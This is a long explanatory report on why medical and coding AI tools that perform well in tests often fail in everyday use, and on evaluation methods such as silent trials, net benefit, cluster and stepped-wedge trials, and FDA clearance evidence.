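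The slowdown METR measured in early 2025 does not apply to current tools. The developers in that trial rejected most of what the AI suggested, whereas companies like Anthropic now rely on AI for nearly all of their code. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that didn't require anyone to give up AI. Participants spent up to eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to reach the level that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The total gain from AI could be larger, since the pilot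 compared one strong model with another. But everyone worked on the same task, which had a clear measure of success, so the figure may not apply to work where people first have to decide what is worth doing.

The tools are still much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves the company's models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six current models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

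It remains unclear how much value the added code provides. Survey researchers usually ask how much faster people work, but METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value to the developer's team or managers. The two can differ widely. Suppose AI lets a programmer build a chart in one hour instead of ten. She works ten times faster, but if she would never have spent ten hours on the chart, it may be worth less to her team than an hour of her ordinary work.

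Anthropic is one of the few places where researchers have compared the growth in code with progress towards a company's main goal. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The increase in code was many times larger. The increases in code and progress are measured from different starting points, and nobody would expect progress to grow in proportion to lines of code, but the contrast resembles the one between code and releases on GitHub.

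A doubling would still be a large gain for any research organisation. METR estimated that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate.

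## What the cases share and where they differ

Every tool in the table did well in a test, a simulation or an early study, but did not do as well in everyday work. The last column shows how strong the evidence is for the everyday result.

| Tool | Test or early result | Result in use | Step that failed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis alerts, version 1 | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 | AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan; 88% of flags wrong | Predicting sepsis before doctors suspected it | Strong on accuracy, weak on deaths |
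| Chest X-ray triage | Much shorter waits in queueing models | Reports 13 hours sooner, diagnoses no sooner | CT scans and appointments after the report | Strong: large randomised trial |
| Older mammogram software (CAD) | 19.5% more cancers found at one centre | 4.1 cancers per 1,000 with or without it | Picking correct marks out of thousands of false ones | Moderate: very large studies, not randomised |
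| Polyp detection | Adenomas in 45% of patients instead of 37% | Between no clear change and 4.9 points more | Turning extra small adenomas into fewer cancers | Strong on detection, weak on cancer |
| Google's eye system | Sensitivity and specificity above 90% | Still accurate, but rejected over a fifth of photographs | Taking a clear photograph | Moderate: no comparison group |
| AI stethoscope | AUROC of 0.85 | No more heart failure diagnoses | Getting doctors to keep using it | Strong: 205 practices randomised |
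| Risk scores for judges | Up to 24.7% less crime, simulated with a different algorithm | Little lasting change in Kentucky and Virginia; more releases in Utah | Getting judges to follow the score | Moderate: two trials and several before-and-after studies |
| Chatbots for patients | Named the condition in 94.9% of tests | Under 34.5% of users named it | Passing on the facts and judging the reply | Strong for written scenarios and older models |
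| AI Consult in Kenya | Experts approved 92% of red alerts | No clear fall in treatment failures | Getting clinicians to act on the alerts | Moderate: randomised, but too small |
| Coding assistants, early 2025 | Solved 40% to 52% of benchmark tasks | Tasks took 19% longer | Checking and correcting the code | Moderate: randomised, but only 16 developers |
| Coding agents, 2025–26 | Solved up to 80% of benchmark tasks | 17 times as much code, 1.3 times as many releases | Reviewing and releasing the code | Moderate: not randomised |

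The sepsis model is the clearest case of a tool that was much less accurate than its developer had reported. In most other rows, the output was good enough to be useful, but something went wrong before or after the system produced it.

### Six causes

Most of the failures have one of six causes, and several have more than one.

In some cases, developers measured the wrong thing. Epic counted predictions made after doctors had begun treating the patient, and SWE-bench Verified passes code that maintainers would reject. Developers who rely on such a test can't tell which of two models is better. Once they fix the test, a better model can help a lot, as version 2 of Epic's model did.

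Inputs can also be worse in use than in the test. Thai nurses took photographs in poor light, and people describing symptoms to a chatbot left out facts. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reports that only 277 of 414 participants had usable images when two Australian practices used glaucoma software. The software's sensitivity on those images was 65%. If glaucoma was equally common among the other participants, the software caught only about 43% of all cases. A better model could read poorer images or ask patients for missing facts, but it couldn't detect a disease that doesn't show in the photograph.

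Some tools went largely unused. A more accurate stethoscope would have wasted less of the London doctors' time on false alarms, but they would still have had to pair it with a phone and type in the results.

Users can misjudge the output, either by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting good advice. A better model gives them less wrong advice to accept, though they may also check it less carefully. It doesn't help users who reject good advice. Judges who knowingly spare young offenders aren't misjudging the output.

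When later steps lack capacity, a better model doesn't help and can make things worse by sending more work to people who are already busy. When the gain was only in a surrogate outcome, a better model may help, but polyp-detection software, for example, would have to find more advanced growths, not just more tiny adenomas.

Coding is the best example of a failure that better models fixed. In early 2025, programmers lost time correcting the AI's code, a problem newer models have largely solved. Delays then came from review and release, which had caused less trouble when there was less code.

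### Do the successes fit?

If these are the main causes, the tools that helped should have avoided them, and mostly they did. In the Swedish MASAI trial, scans with a high score went to a second radiologist whether or not the first one believed the score. The Mayo Clinic's heart algorithm ran automatically on ECGs that doctors had already ordered.

Other trials show the same contrast. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which predictions of death, combined with prompts to doctors, led to more conversations with cancer patients about the care they wanted. In another, software identified patients at high risk of a stroke, but doctors did not prescribe blood thinners more often. In a third, patients who got an AI result for diabetic eye disease immediately were more likely to go to their referral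 appointment than those who waited for a clinician to grade the images, a benefit that remained unproven in Thailand.

A list of six causes can explain almost any result after the fact. Studies that keep the model the same and change something around it are a harder test of those causes. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, clinicians left far fewer alerts unresolved after Penda made the software faster and coached them. Alerts about brain haemorrhages saved no time at an American practice until it reordered the reading queue.

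Jain and colleagues report a similar result for software that searches patient records for signs of dementia. Doctors newly diagnosed dementia in 10.3% of patients with the software and 12.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the clinics also gave patients a questionnaire, the figure rose to 15.4%. No group had the questionnaire alone, though, so the questionnaire may account for the entire increase.

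The success of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model in Cleveland fits the pattern of the other cases less well. The model's test was badly flawed, but patients got antibiotics sooner when its alerts also went to a pharmacist.

### People and AI together

Patients using chatbots and doctors using GPT-4 for diagnosis did worse than the models alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for this pattern in 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary.

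On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which was stronger. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with these accuracies:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
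| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people working with AI did better than either alone where people were stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, people working with AI will do worse than the AI alone more often as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

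Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents did the searching and data extraction. In 420 papers, nearly all of them new, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

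Neither analysis shows that hospitals should remove the doctor. Most of the experiments measured performance on a set task, and a hospital may need a doctor for legal or safety reasons. The hospital also has to know in advance whether the doctor or the AI will perform better.

In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Those experiments may also have differed in other ways, and the 2024 analysis included only three that had planned such a split in advance. Still, in most of the earlier experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

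### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

It is hard to choose well between one's own judgement and an AI's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the chance of various abnormalities on past patients' chest X-rays. They worked with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as correct.

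The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions with theirs in the best possible way would have given 0.88. But seeing the predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

They took the AI's predictions into account, moving their own estimates about 18% closer to them. Their accuracy rose when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

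Someone who weighs evidence correctly can't do worse on average by having more of it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came partly from the same image.

An invented example shows how the second mistake does harm. One patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, so it shouldn't change her estimate. If she counts it as new evidence of equal strength, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. Even if she only doubles the odds because she doesn't fully trust the AI, she ends up at 47%.

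Radiologists can trust an AI too little overall and still follow it in the wrong cases. The finding that they underweight AI is therefore consistent with the mammography experiment in which they followed false ratings.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using AI. This assumes that radiologists keep making the same mistakes. The radiologists in the study saw only 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started, and more practice or training might help. The main results also cover only two broad kinds of abnormality and an algorithm published in 2019.

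### When a harmful model looks accurate

Accuracy can also mislead once staff act on a prediction, because their actions change the outcomes that researchers later use to check it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

Suppose a model sorts 200 patients into 100 at high risk and 100 at low risk, and 50 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients die. Pairing each of the 60 patients who died with each of the 140 survivors gives 8,400 pairs. In 4,500 of them, the patient who died was at high risk and the survivor at low risk, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 3,400, both had the same score, which counts as half right. The AUROC is therefore (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or 0.74.

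Now staff see the scores and withhold a treatment from the high-risk patients because it seems futile. The treatment had been saving 20 of them, so 70 die. The table also includes the opposite case, in which staff give high-risk patients extra treatment that saves 20 more:

| | High-risk deaths | Low-risk deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before staff use the model | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.74 |
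| Staff withhold treatment from high-risk patients | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.81 |
| Staff give high-risk patients extra treatment | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.66 |

The harmful use raises the model's AUROC and the helpful use lowers it, so a hospital that watched only the AUROC might keep the model when it was doing harm and withdraw it when it was helping.

The model predicted that 50% of patients would die and 70% did, so a hospital could notice the harm by comparing the two rates. But it might conclude that the model had underestimated the risk and retrain it on the new data. The prediction would then rise to 70% and give staff even more reason to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove for a simple setting that a model whose predictions match the actual rates both before and after staff start using it has changed no outcomes and is useless for deciding on treatment.

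One example is radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example with ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. If doctors refuse it to a group with poor predicted survival, they will never find out that improvements in the machine have made it worthwhile for that group.

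Both examples are hypothetical, but the conditions for this kind of harm exist, since doctors use real scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook. None of the studies behind the cases in the first table reported such harm. The helpful version may matter more for sepsis alerts, because a correct alert looks like a false alarm if it leads doctors to prevent the sepsis.

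### How common is failure?

Many of the cases in the first table are well known because they disappointed, so they can't be used to answer this. Reviews of randomised trials report much more favourable results. Han and colleagues found 86 trials of AI in patient care published between 2018 and late 2023, and 70 of them (81%) had a favourable main result. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) classed 40 of 54 trials (74%) as positive and one as negative. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) counted 22 of 31 trials (71%) in heart and circulatory disease as positive.

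An older and less favourable review, *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021), found no significant benefit in 25 of 65 trials (38%), although the tools had generally done well in development. More than half of those tools used traditional statistics. The reviews also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Many trials never reach a review. Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025) report in a *Correction* to *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* that researchers disclosed results within three years for only 27 of 74 randomised AI trials (36%) that ended before 2021. If 81% of the disclosed trials were favourable and none of the others were, the true success rate would be about 30%. If the others did equally well, it would be 81%. Some of the missing results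 may just be late, but researchers and companies have more reason to publish favourable results, so the true rate is probably below 81%.

The published trials also have weaknesses. In Han and colleagues' review, 63% of trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial analysed 359 patients. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites an earlier review by Lam and colleagues in which 77% of 39 trials were positive but only about a fifth had a low risk of bias. Ong and colleagues gave a low-risk rating to 7 of the 31 trials they assessed.

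How a trial defines success matters even more. About half of the trials in Han and colleagues' review mainly measured how well AI or its users detected or diagnosed disease. Nearly all the trials in colonoscopy and other work on the digestive system were of this kind, and that field accounted for 29 of the 70 favourable results.

Evidence on patients' health is scarcer and more mixed. Ong and colleagues pooled trials of AI that interprets heart images or similar data and found 26% fewer heart attacks and other major events (confidence interval 4% to 42%), but rated the certainty of this evidence low or very low. Taj and colleagues found lower mortality in four of nine studies of AI in internal medicine, only one of which was randomised. In primary care, Jain and colleagues found just two trials that measured outcomes patients would notice. Neither showed a benefit, and in one, patients with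 muscle and joint pain had better physical function with usual care.

Most published trials of medical AI meet their own measure of success, but nobody knows what share of the tools in use improve patients' health. The FDA has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools, according to Handler, but far fewer have been through a randomised trial.

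## Evaluations that would have caught the failures

Most AI tools will never go through a large randomised trial, but cheaper tests would have caught many of the failures. Some of these tests need only old records and a few weeks' work. No single test catches every fault, so a hospital or company can start with the cheapest and pay for the next one only if the tool passes.

### Testing the model on local records

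A hospital can test the finished model on its own past patients. It first has to define a true case, preferably as a condition its doctors would want to treat rather than by billing records, because billing habits vary between departments. It then sets the alert threshold that staff would use and counts the cases caught, cases missed and alerts per day. A test like this at Michigan showed that Epic's first sepsis model had low accuracy there, but only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it.

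The records must contain enough cases. If a model catches 60 of 100 cases, its true sensitivity could be between about 50% and 70%. When 3% of patients have the condition, finding 100 cases takes more than 3,000 records. Checking subgroups takes even more records, but it can reveal a weakness that the overall figure hides. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 for version 2 of Epic's model, but only 0.75 among patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases.

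The test also has to score the model at the moment of decision. Researchers cut off each record at a point when a warning would still have been useful, such as just before the first antibiotic order. They count only the alerts staff would have received, leaving out repeats the system mutes. This would have shown how much the score of Epic's first model depended on doctors' own suspicions.

Even this can overstate how well a tool works if staff enter information late, as some of the Kenyan clinicians did. A test that treated their notes as available during the visit would credit the tool with advice that came too late to use.

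### Net benefit

The hospital still has to decide whether the true alarms are worth the false ones. Net benefit puts both on one scale, using a threshold probability, pₜ, which is the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary procedure. Doctors should then do the procedure when the risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. A threshold of 5% implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out. The formula is:

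net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of patients. The last term converts false alarms into the number of true alarms they cancel out. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* recommends comparing the result with acting on every patient and with acting on nobody, which has a net benefit of zero.

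The Tufts data make a good example. Counted per patient, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 3.3% of hospitalisations involved sepsis. Per 1,000 hospitalisations, that means about 20 true alarms and 120 false ones:

| Lowest risk at which a check is worthwhile | Net benefit of the alerts, per 1,000 | Net benefit of checking everyone, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | −18 |
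| 10% | 7 | −75 |
| 20% | −10 | −209 |

At 5%, the alerts are worth as much as finding 14 septic patients with no false alarms, but at 20% the hospital would do better without the alerts.

The net benefit is above zero exactly when the PPV is higher than the threshold probability. The PPV at Tufts was 14.5% when counted per patient, so the alerts have a positive net benefit at thresholds of 5% and 10%. It was about 4% when counted per prediction, which is too low even for the 5% threshold. A hospital has to choose the way of counting that matches its work. The per-patient figure is closer to the truth if a nurse examines the patient once, and the per-prediction figure is closer if someone has to respond every time the score is high.

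Net benefit is calculated as if staff have time to act on every alert and always do, so it can rule out a bad tool but can't show that a good one will help.

### Finding out where the delay is

Before paying for a tool that is supposed to save time, a buyer can collect the dates and times of each step in past patients' care and work out how much of the total wait would disappear if the AI's step took no time. For the chest X-rays in LungIMPACT, that was 47 hours out of 46 days. The researchers designed the trial to detect a reduction of ten days, which faster reporting could achieve only by speeding up the later steps as well.

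Immediate reporting at Homerton saved a month by catching patients before they went home. A map of the process would have missed that if it listed only the length of each step. The map also has to show where patients leave, wait for a phone call or join another queue. Mapping work the same way in a software company would show how much of a feature's ten hours goes on writing code.

### Silent trials

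In a silent trial, the model runs live at the site of use, but staff don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model predicted from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On stored images, its AUROC was 0.90. Between August and December 2020, a separate team ran it on new patients while doctors treated them as usual. On these patients, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney.

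The new patients were younger, and more of the affected kidneys were on the right, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was the image format. The stored images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.84 without any new training data. The team then retrained the model with the new cases added, and its AUROC reached 0.92 in a second silent trial.

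No test on the stored images could have revealed this fault, and it would have made the model useless on its first day. Silent trials also reveal missing data, slow responses and the real number of alerts. Nobody acts on the output, so the predictions can't change the outcomes that researchers use to check them. Silent trials can also be easier to get approved. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS hospital trust that could treat its silent trial as a service evaluation because the workflow stayed the same.

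If every hospital had run Epic's first sepsis model silently, without showing its alerts to staff, each would have seen the model's false alarms on its own patients before nurses did. But a silent trial would not have revealed the slow CT appointments in LungIMPACT or the doctors who stopped using the stethoscope. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise notes that a silent trial can't directly show improvements in pathologists' workload or reporting times.

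Many silent trials also measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patients at that site.

### Watching real users with real inputs

Some faults appear only when people use the tool. In a small user study, researchers watch a few dozen people use it in their ordinary work, with their own patients, photographs or questions. They note which inputs the tool rejects, what users misunderstand and how long each step takes.

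A small study can catch common problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance of seeing it at least once among n users is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 users, the chance is 96% for a problem that affects one user in ten and 26% for one that affects one in a hundred.

A week of observation in a few Thai clinics would have revealed the rejected photographs. Watching thirty members of the public use a chatbot would have been enough to show that people leave out symptoms. A similar short trial would have shown London doctors typing in the stethoscope's results by hand. Many of them gave up within a year, which the trial would not have shown, because people try harder when a tool is new and someone is watching. Detecting rare harms takes far more users.

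### Blind review by the people who must accept the work

When a tool produces code, reports or treatment plans, the people who normally approve such work can judge a sample without knowing who or what produced it. METR's study used this design and found that software maintainers would reject about half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

The sample has to include work by people for comparison, because the maintainers rejected nearly a third of that too. Having several reviewers for each item also helps, since the doctors who rated the Kenyan visits often disagreed.

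Blind review costs much less than a trial, and researchers can repeat it for each new model. But reviewers see only the finished work, so they can't tell whether the tool saved anyone time. They may also miss the same hidden faults they miss in ordinary reviews.

### Choosing what to randomise

Only a comparison with similar people who don't have the tool can show how much difference it makes. Researchers can assign the tool by chance in several ways:

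| Unit | Example | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or task | MASAI, METR's coding trials | Needs the fewest patients or tasks | The same staff work with and without the tool |
| Day | LungIMPACT | Easy to switch on and off | The same staff work on both kinds of day |
| User | AI Consult in Kenya | Each person works in one way throughout | Colleagues share what they learn, and their patients may differ |
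| Clinic | TRICORDER | Whole teams can change how they work | Needs many clinics |

Staff who learn from the tool may also do better without it, which hides part of the benefit. If they lose skill instead, as the Polish endoscopists may have done, the tool looks better than it is. Randomising clinics avoids both problems, as long as staff don't move between them.

Because LungIMPACT randomised days, the hospitals could put up notices about the study instead of asking each patient for consent. Only one person opted out. Asking more than 86,000 patients would have been impractical, and Woznitza and colleagues feared it would also make staff pay unusual attention to the scans. But this design meant they had to leave the software's findings visible in both groups, so they could test only the reordering.

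### The price of randomising clinics

Patients at one clinic resemble each other because they share doctors, equipment and a neighbourhood. The hundredth patient from the same clinic therefore adds less information than a patient from a new one. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinics. With m patients per clinic, a trial needs this many times the sample of one that randomises patients:

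1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 100 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.02, the result is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so the trial needs about three times as many patients. Even a small ICC is expensive when clinics are large. Suppose a trial would need 2,000 patients if it randomised them individually:

| Patients per clinic | Multiplier | Patients needed | Clinics needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.98 | 5,960 | 60 |
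| 1,000 | 20.98 | 41,960 | 42 |

Enrolling ten times as many patients per clinic reduces the number of clinics needed by less than a third. With this ICC, each clinic adds at most as much information as 50 independent patients (1/ICC), so the trial needs at least 40 clinics however large they are. A company with data from only five hospitals can't make up for the missing hospitals by offering millions of records.

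Days are clusters too, but they can reduce statistical power much less. In LungIMPACT, each site found fewer than one lung cancer a day on average, so there was hardly any clustering in the time to diagnosis.

Cluster trials can also find benefits. In one trial of CONCERN, an early warning system for ward patients, mortality was 35.6% lower with the system. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), who list the trial in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, caution that other improvement projects may have been running at the same time.

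### Starting sites in random order

Hospitals often refuse to join a trial in which they might never get the tool. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site gets it eventually, and chance decides the order. Suppose three groups of hospitals start one quarter apart. The tool does nothing, but deaths are falling everywhere because of better treatment:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
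|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate everywhere | 10% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| First group | Without | With | With | With |
| Second group | Without | Without | With | With |
| Third group | Without | Without | Without | With |

The average death rate is 7.7% in the periods with the tool and 9.3% in those without it, so a simple comparison makes a useless tool appear to reduce deaths. The analysis has to compare hospitals in the same quarter. In quarter 2, for instance, the rate is 9% in all three groups, so the comparison shows no benefit.

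A stepped-wedge design would have strengthened the studies of sepsis alerts that compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced them. Amusa and colleagues describe a stepped-wedge trial of a digital early warning system that found no change in intensive care admissions, length of stay or deaths. Every site has the tool by the end of such a trial, so if it turns out to be useless, all of them have already paid for it. The trial is also harder to interpret if staff take months to learn the tool, because the effect then depends on how long each site has used it.

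### Recording use, overrides and workload

To explain a disappointing trial result, researchers need to know not only patients' outcomes but also who used the tool, how often they rejected its advice and why, and how much time it took. Amusa and colleagues describe an early warning score at two Duke University hospitals that sent 175,357 alerts in a year, more than 100 a day for some patients. It had no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Nurses had ignored 86% of the alerts, so the hospitals knew to look at the alerts before blaming the treatments. Another Duke model predicted which patients would return to hospital, but staff could offer extra help to only about a quarter of those it flagged, a problem that a more accurate model would not have fixed.

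It also helps to run the tool silently in the comparison group, as Penda did in Kenya. Researchers can then compare patients whose alerts were shown with patients whose alerts were hidden. In the first section's example, the tool flags 121 of 1,000 patients and about one of them benefits. The benefit is easier to detect among the flagged patients because the rate is about eight times higher than among all 1,000. The comparison is fair only for each patient's first alert, because treatment can change whether later alerts occur. This method also requires a tool that runs automatically on every patient. In TRICORDER, doctors chose whom to examine with the stethoscope, so researchers couldn't identify the matching patients at the other practices.

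### Monitoring after launch

A tool that worked at launch can stop working when patients, equipment or software change. Amusa and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic, after which the hospital temporarily switched it off. Alert counts are a good early sign of trouble because a hospital can check them every day without waiting to learn who was ill. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* also recommends watching for new scanners, failures, model updates and differences between groups of patients.

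Accuracy becomes harder to interpret once staff act on the predictions, since a prevented case looks like a false alarm. One solution is to keep hiding the predictions from staff for a random tenth of patients and compare those patients' outcomes with everyone else's. This takes about 2.8 times as many patients as an even split for the same precision, but a large hospital system will eventually see that many. Withholding the tool is hard to justify if it has a proven benefit.

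Few organisations seem to monitor their tools this closely. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

### Are trials too slow for models that keep changing?

The LungIMPACT trial began in July 2023, and its results came out in March 2026. The software stayed at version 4.0 throughout. Language models change much faster, so a trial of one can be out of date before it ends, as happened with METR's first study of programmers.

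But a new model makes an old trial obsolete only if the old model caused the result. Woznitza and colleagues argue that a more accurate algorithm would not have changed their result, because the software already flagged the vast majority of the cancers and patients would still have waited for a CT.

Where the model matters, researchers can randomise access to a tool that its developer keeps updating. One group uses whatever version is current, and the other works without the tool. The trial measures the average effect across versions, which is what a buyer of a regularly updated product gets, but that average can hide a harmful update. If the tool saves ten minutes per task for half the trial and wastes ten for the other half, the average effect is zero. Recording the version used for each patient or task lets researchers estimate each version's effect separately, but each estimate uses only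 part of the sample.

Organisations can also randomise a rollout they already plan. A company that can train only 50 employees a month can choose them by lot. Penda measured an effect on clinical errors within about three months because errors were common and immediately visible. The method is much less help with rare outcomes such as deaths, or slow ones such as cancers, because everyone may have the tool before enough cases occur.

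### When nobody will work without AI

These methods need people who are willing to work without the tool. METR's second coding trial had trouble because many developers were unwilling to do so, and paying them more would solve only part of the problem.

Researchers can instead compare two versions, as METR did in its pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. If each of three new versions makes people 1.2 times as fast as the one before, people work 1.73 times as fast with the last version as with the starting one. The gain over working unaided also depends on how the starting version compares with no AI. If tasks took 19% longer with the starting version than without AI, people work 1.73/1.19, or about 1.45, times as fast with the last version as they do unaided.

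Researchers can also randomise encouragement, such as training or reminders, and leave everyone free to choose whether to use the tool. Suppose 80% of the encouraged group use it, compared with 60% of the others, and the encouraged group finishes 2% more tasks. If encouragement works only by increasing use, the tool helped the people it persuaded finish about 10% more tasks. But the researchers have to detect a difference a fifth as large as that effect, which takes about 25 times the sample. The result also applies only to people who used the tool because they were encouraged, and enthusiasts may gain more.

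Blind review and pathway mapping don't require anyone to give up AI. They can show whether more finished work reaches the people who use it, though they can't measure how much time AI saves.

### Reporting guidelines

Several guidelines list what researchers should report about a medical AI tool. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that build or test prediction models. DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale use with clinicians, including safety and human factors. CONSORT-AI covers reports of randomised trials, and SPIRIT-AI covers their protocols. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* explains that trial reports should describe the inputs the tool needs, how people work with it, and how the researchers handled errors and updates.

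This would help a hospital notice, for example, that a trial had used trained staff to take every photograph. But the guidelines concern reporting, so a study can follow them fully and still measure the wrong outcome. They are also voluntary. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* cites an average compliance of 63% with CLAIM, a similar checklist for medical imaging.

Silent trials have no formal guidelines yet. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), an international project called CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

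### What American regulators require

Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. It doesn't have to show that patients do better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for public evidence on every AI device that the agency had authorised by December 2025:

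| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 | 0.2% |

Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices were linked to a trial. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate outcome.

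The true number of devices tested on patients' outcomes is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in the FDA's device summaries to one American registry. That search would miss trials in other registries, such as LungIMPACT, and many trials that began after clearance. Han and colleagues found 86 randomised trials of medical AI, though not all tested devices authorised in the United States. But even if Abulibdeh and colleagues missed nine out of ten of the devices tested on patients' outcomes, the true share would be only about 2%.

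Companies have little reason to do more. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit, while a trial is expensive and might not find one.

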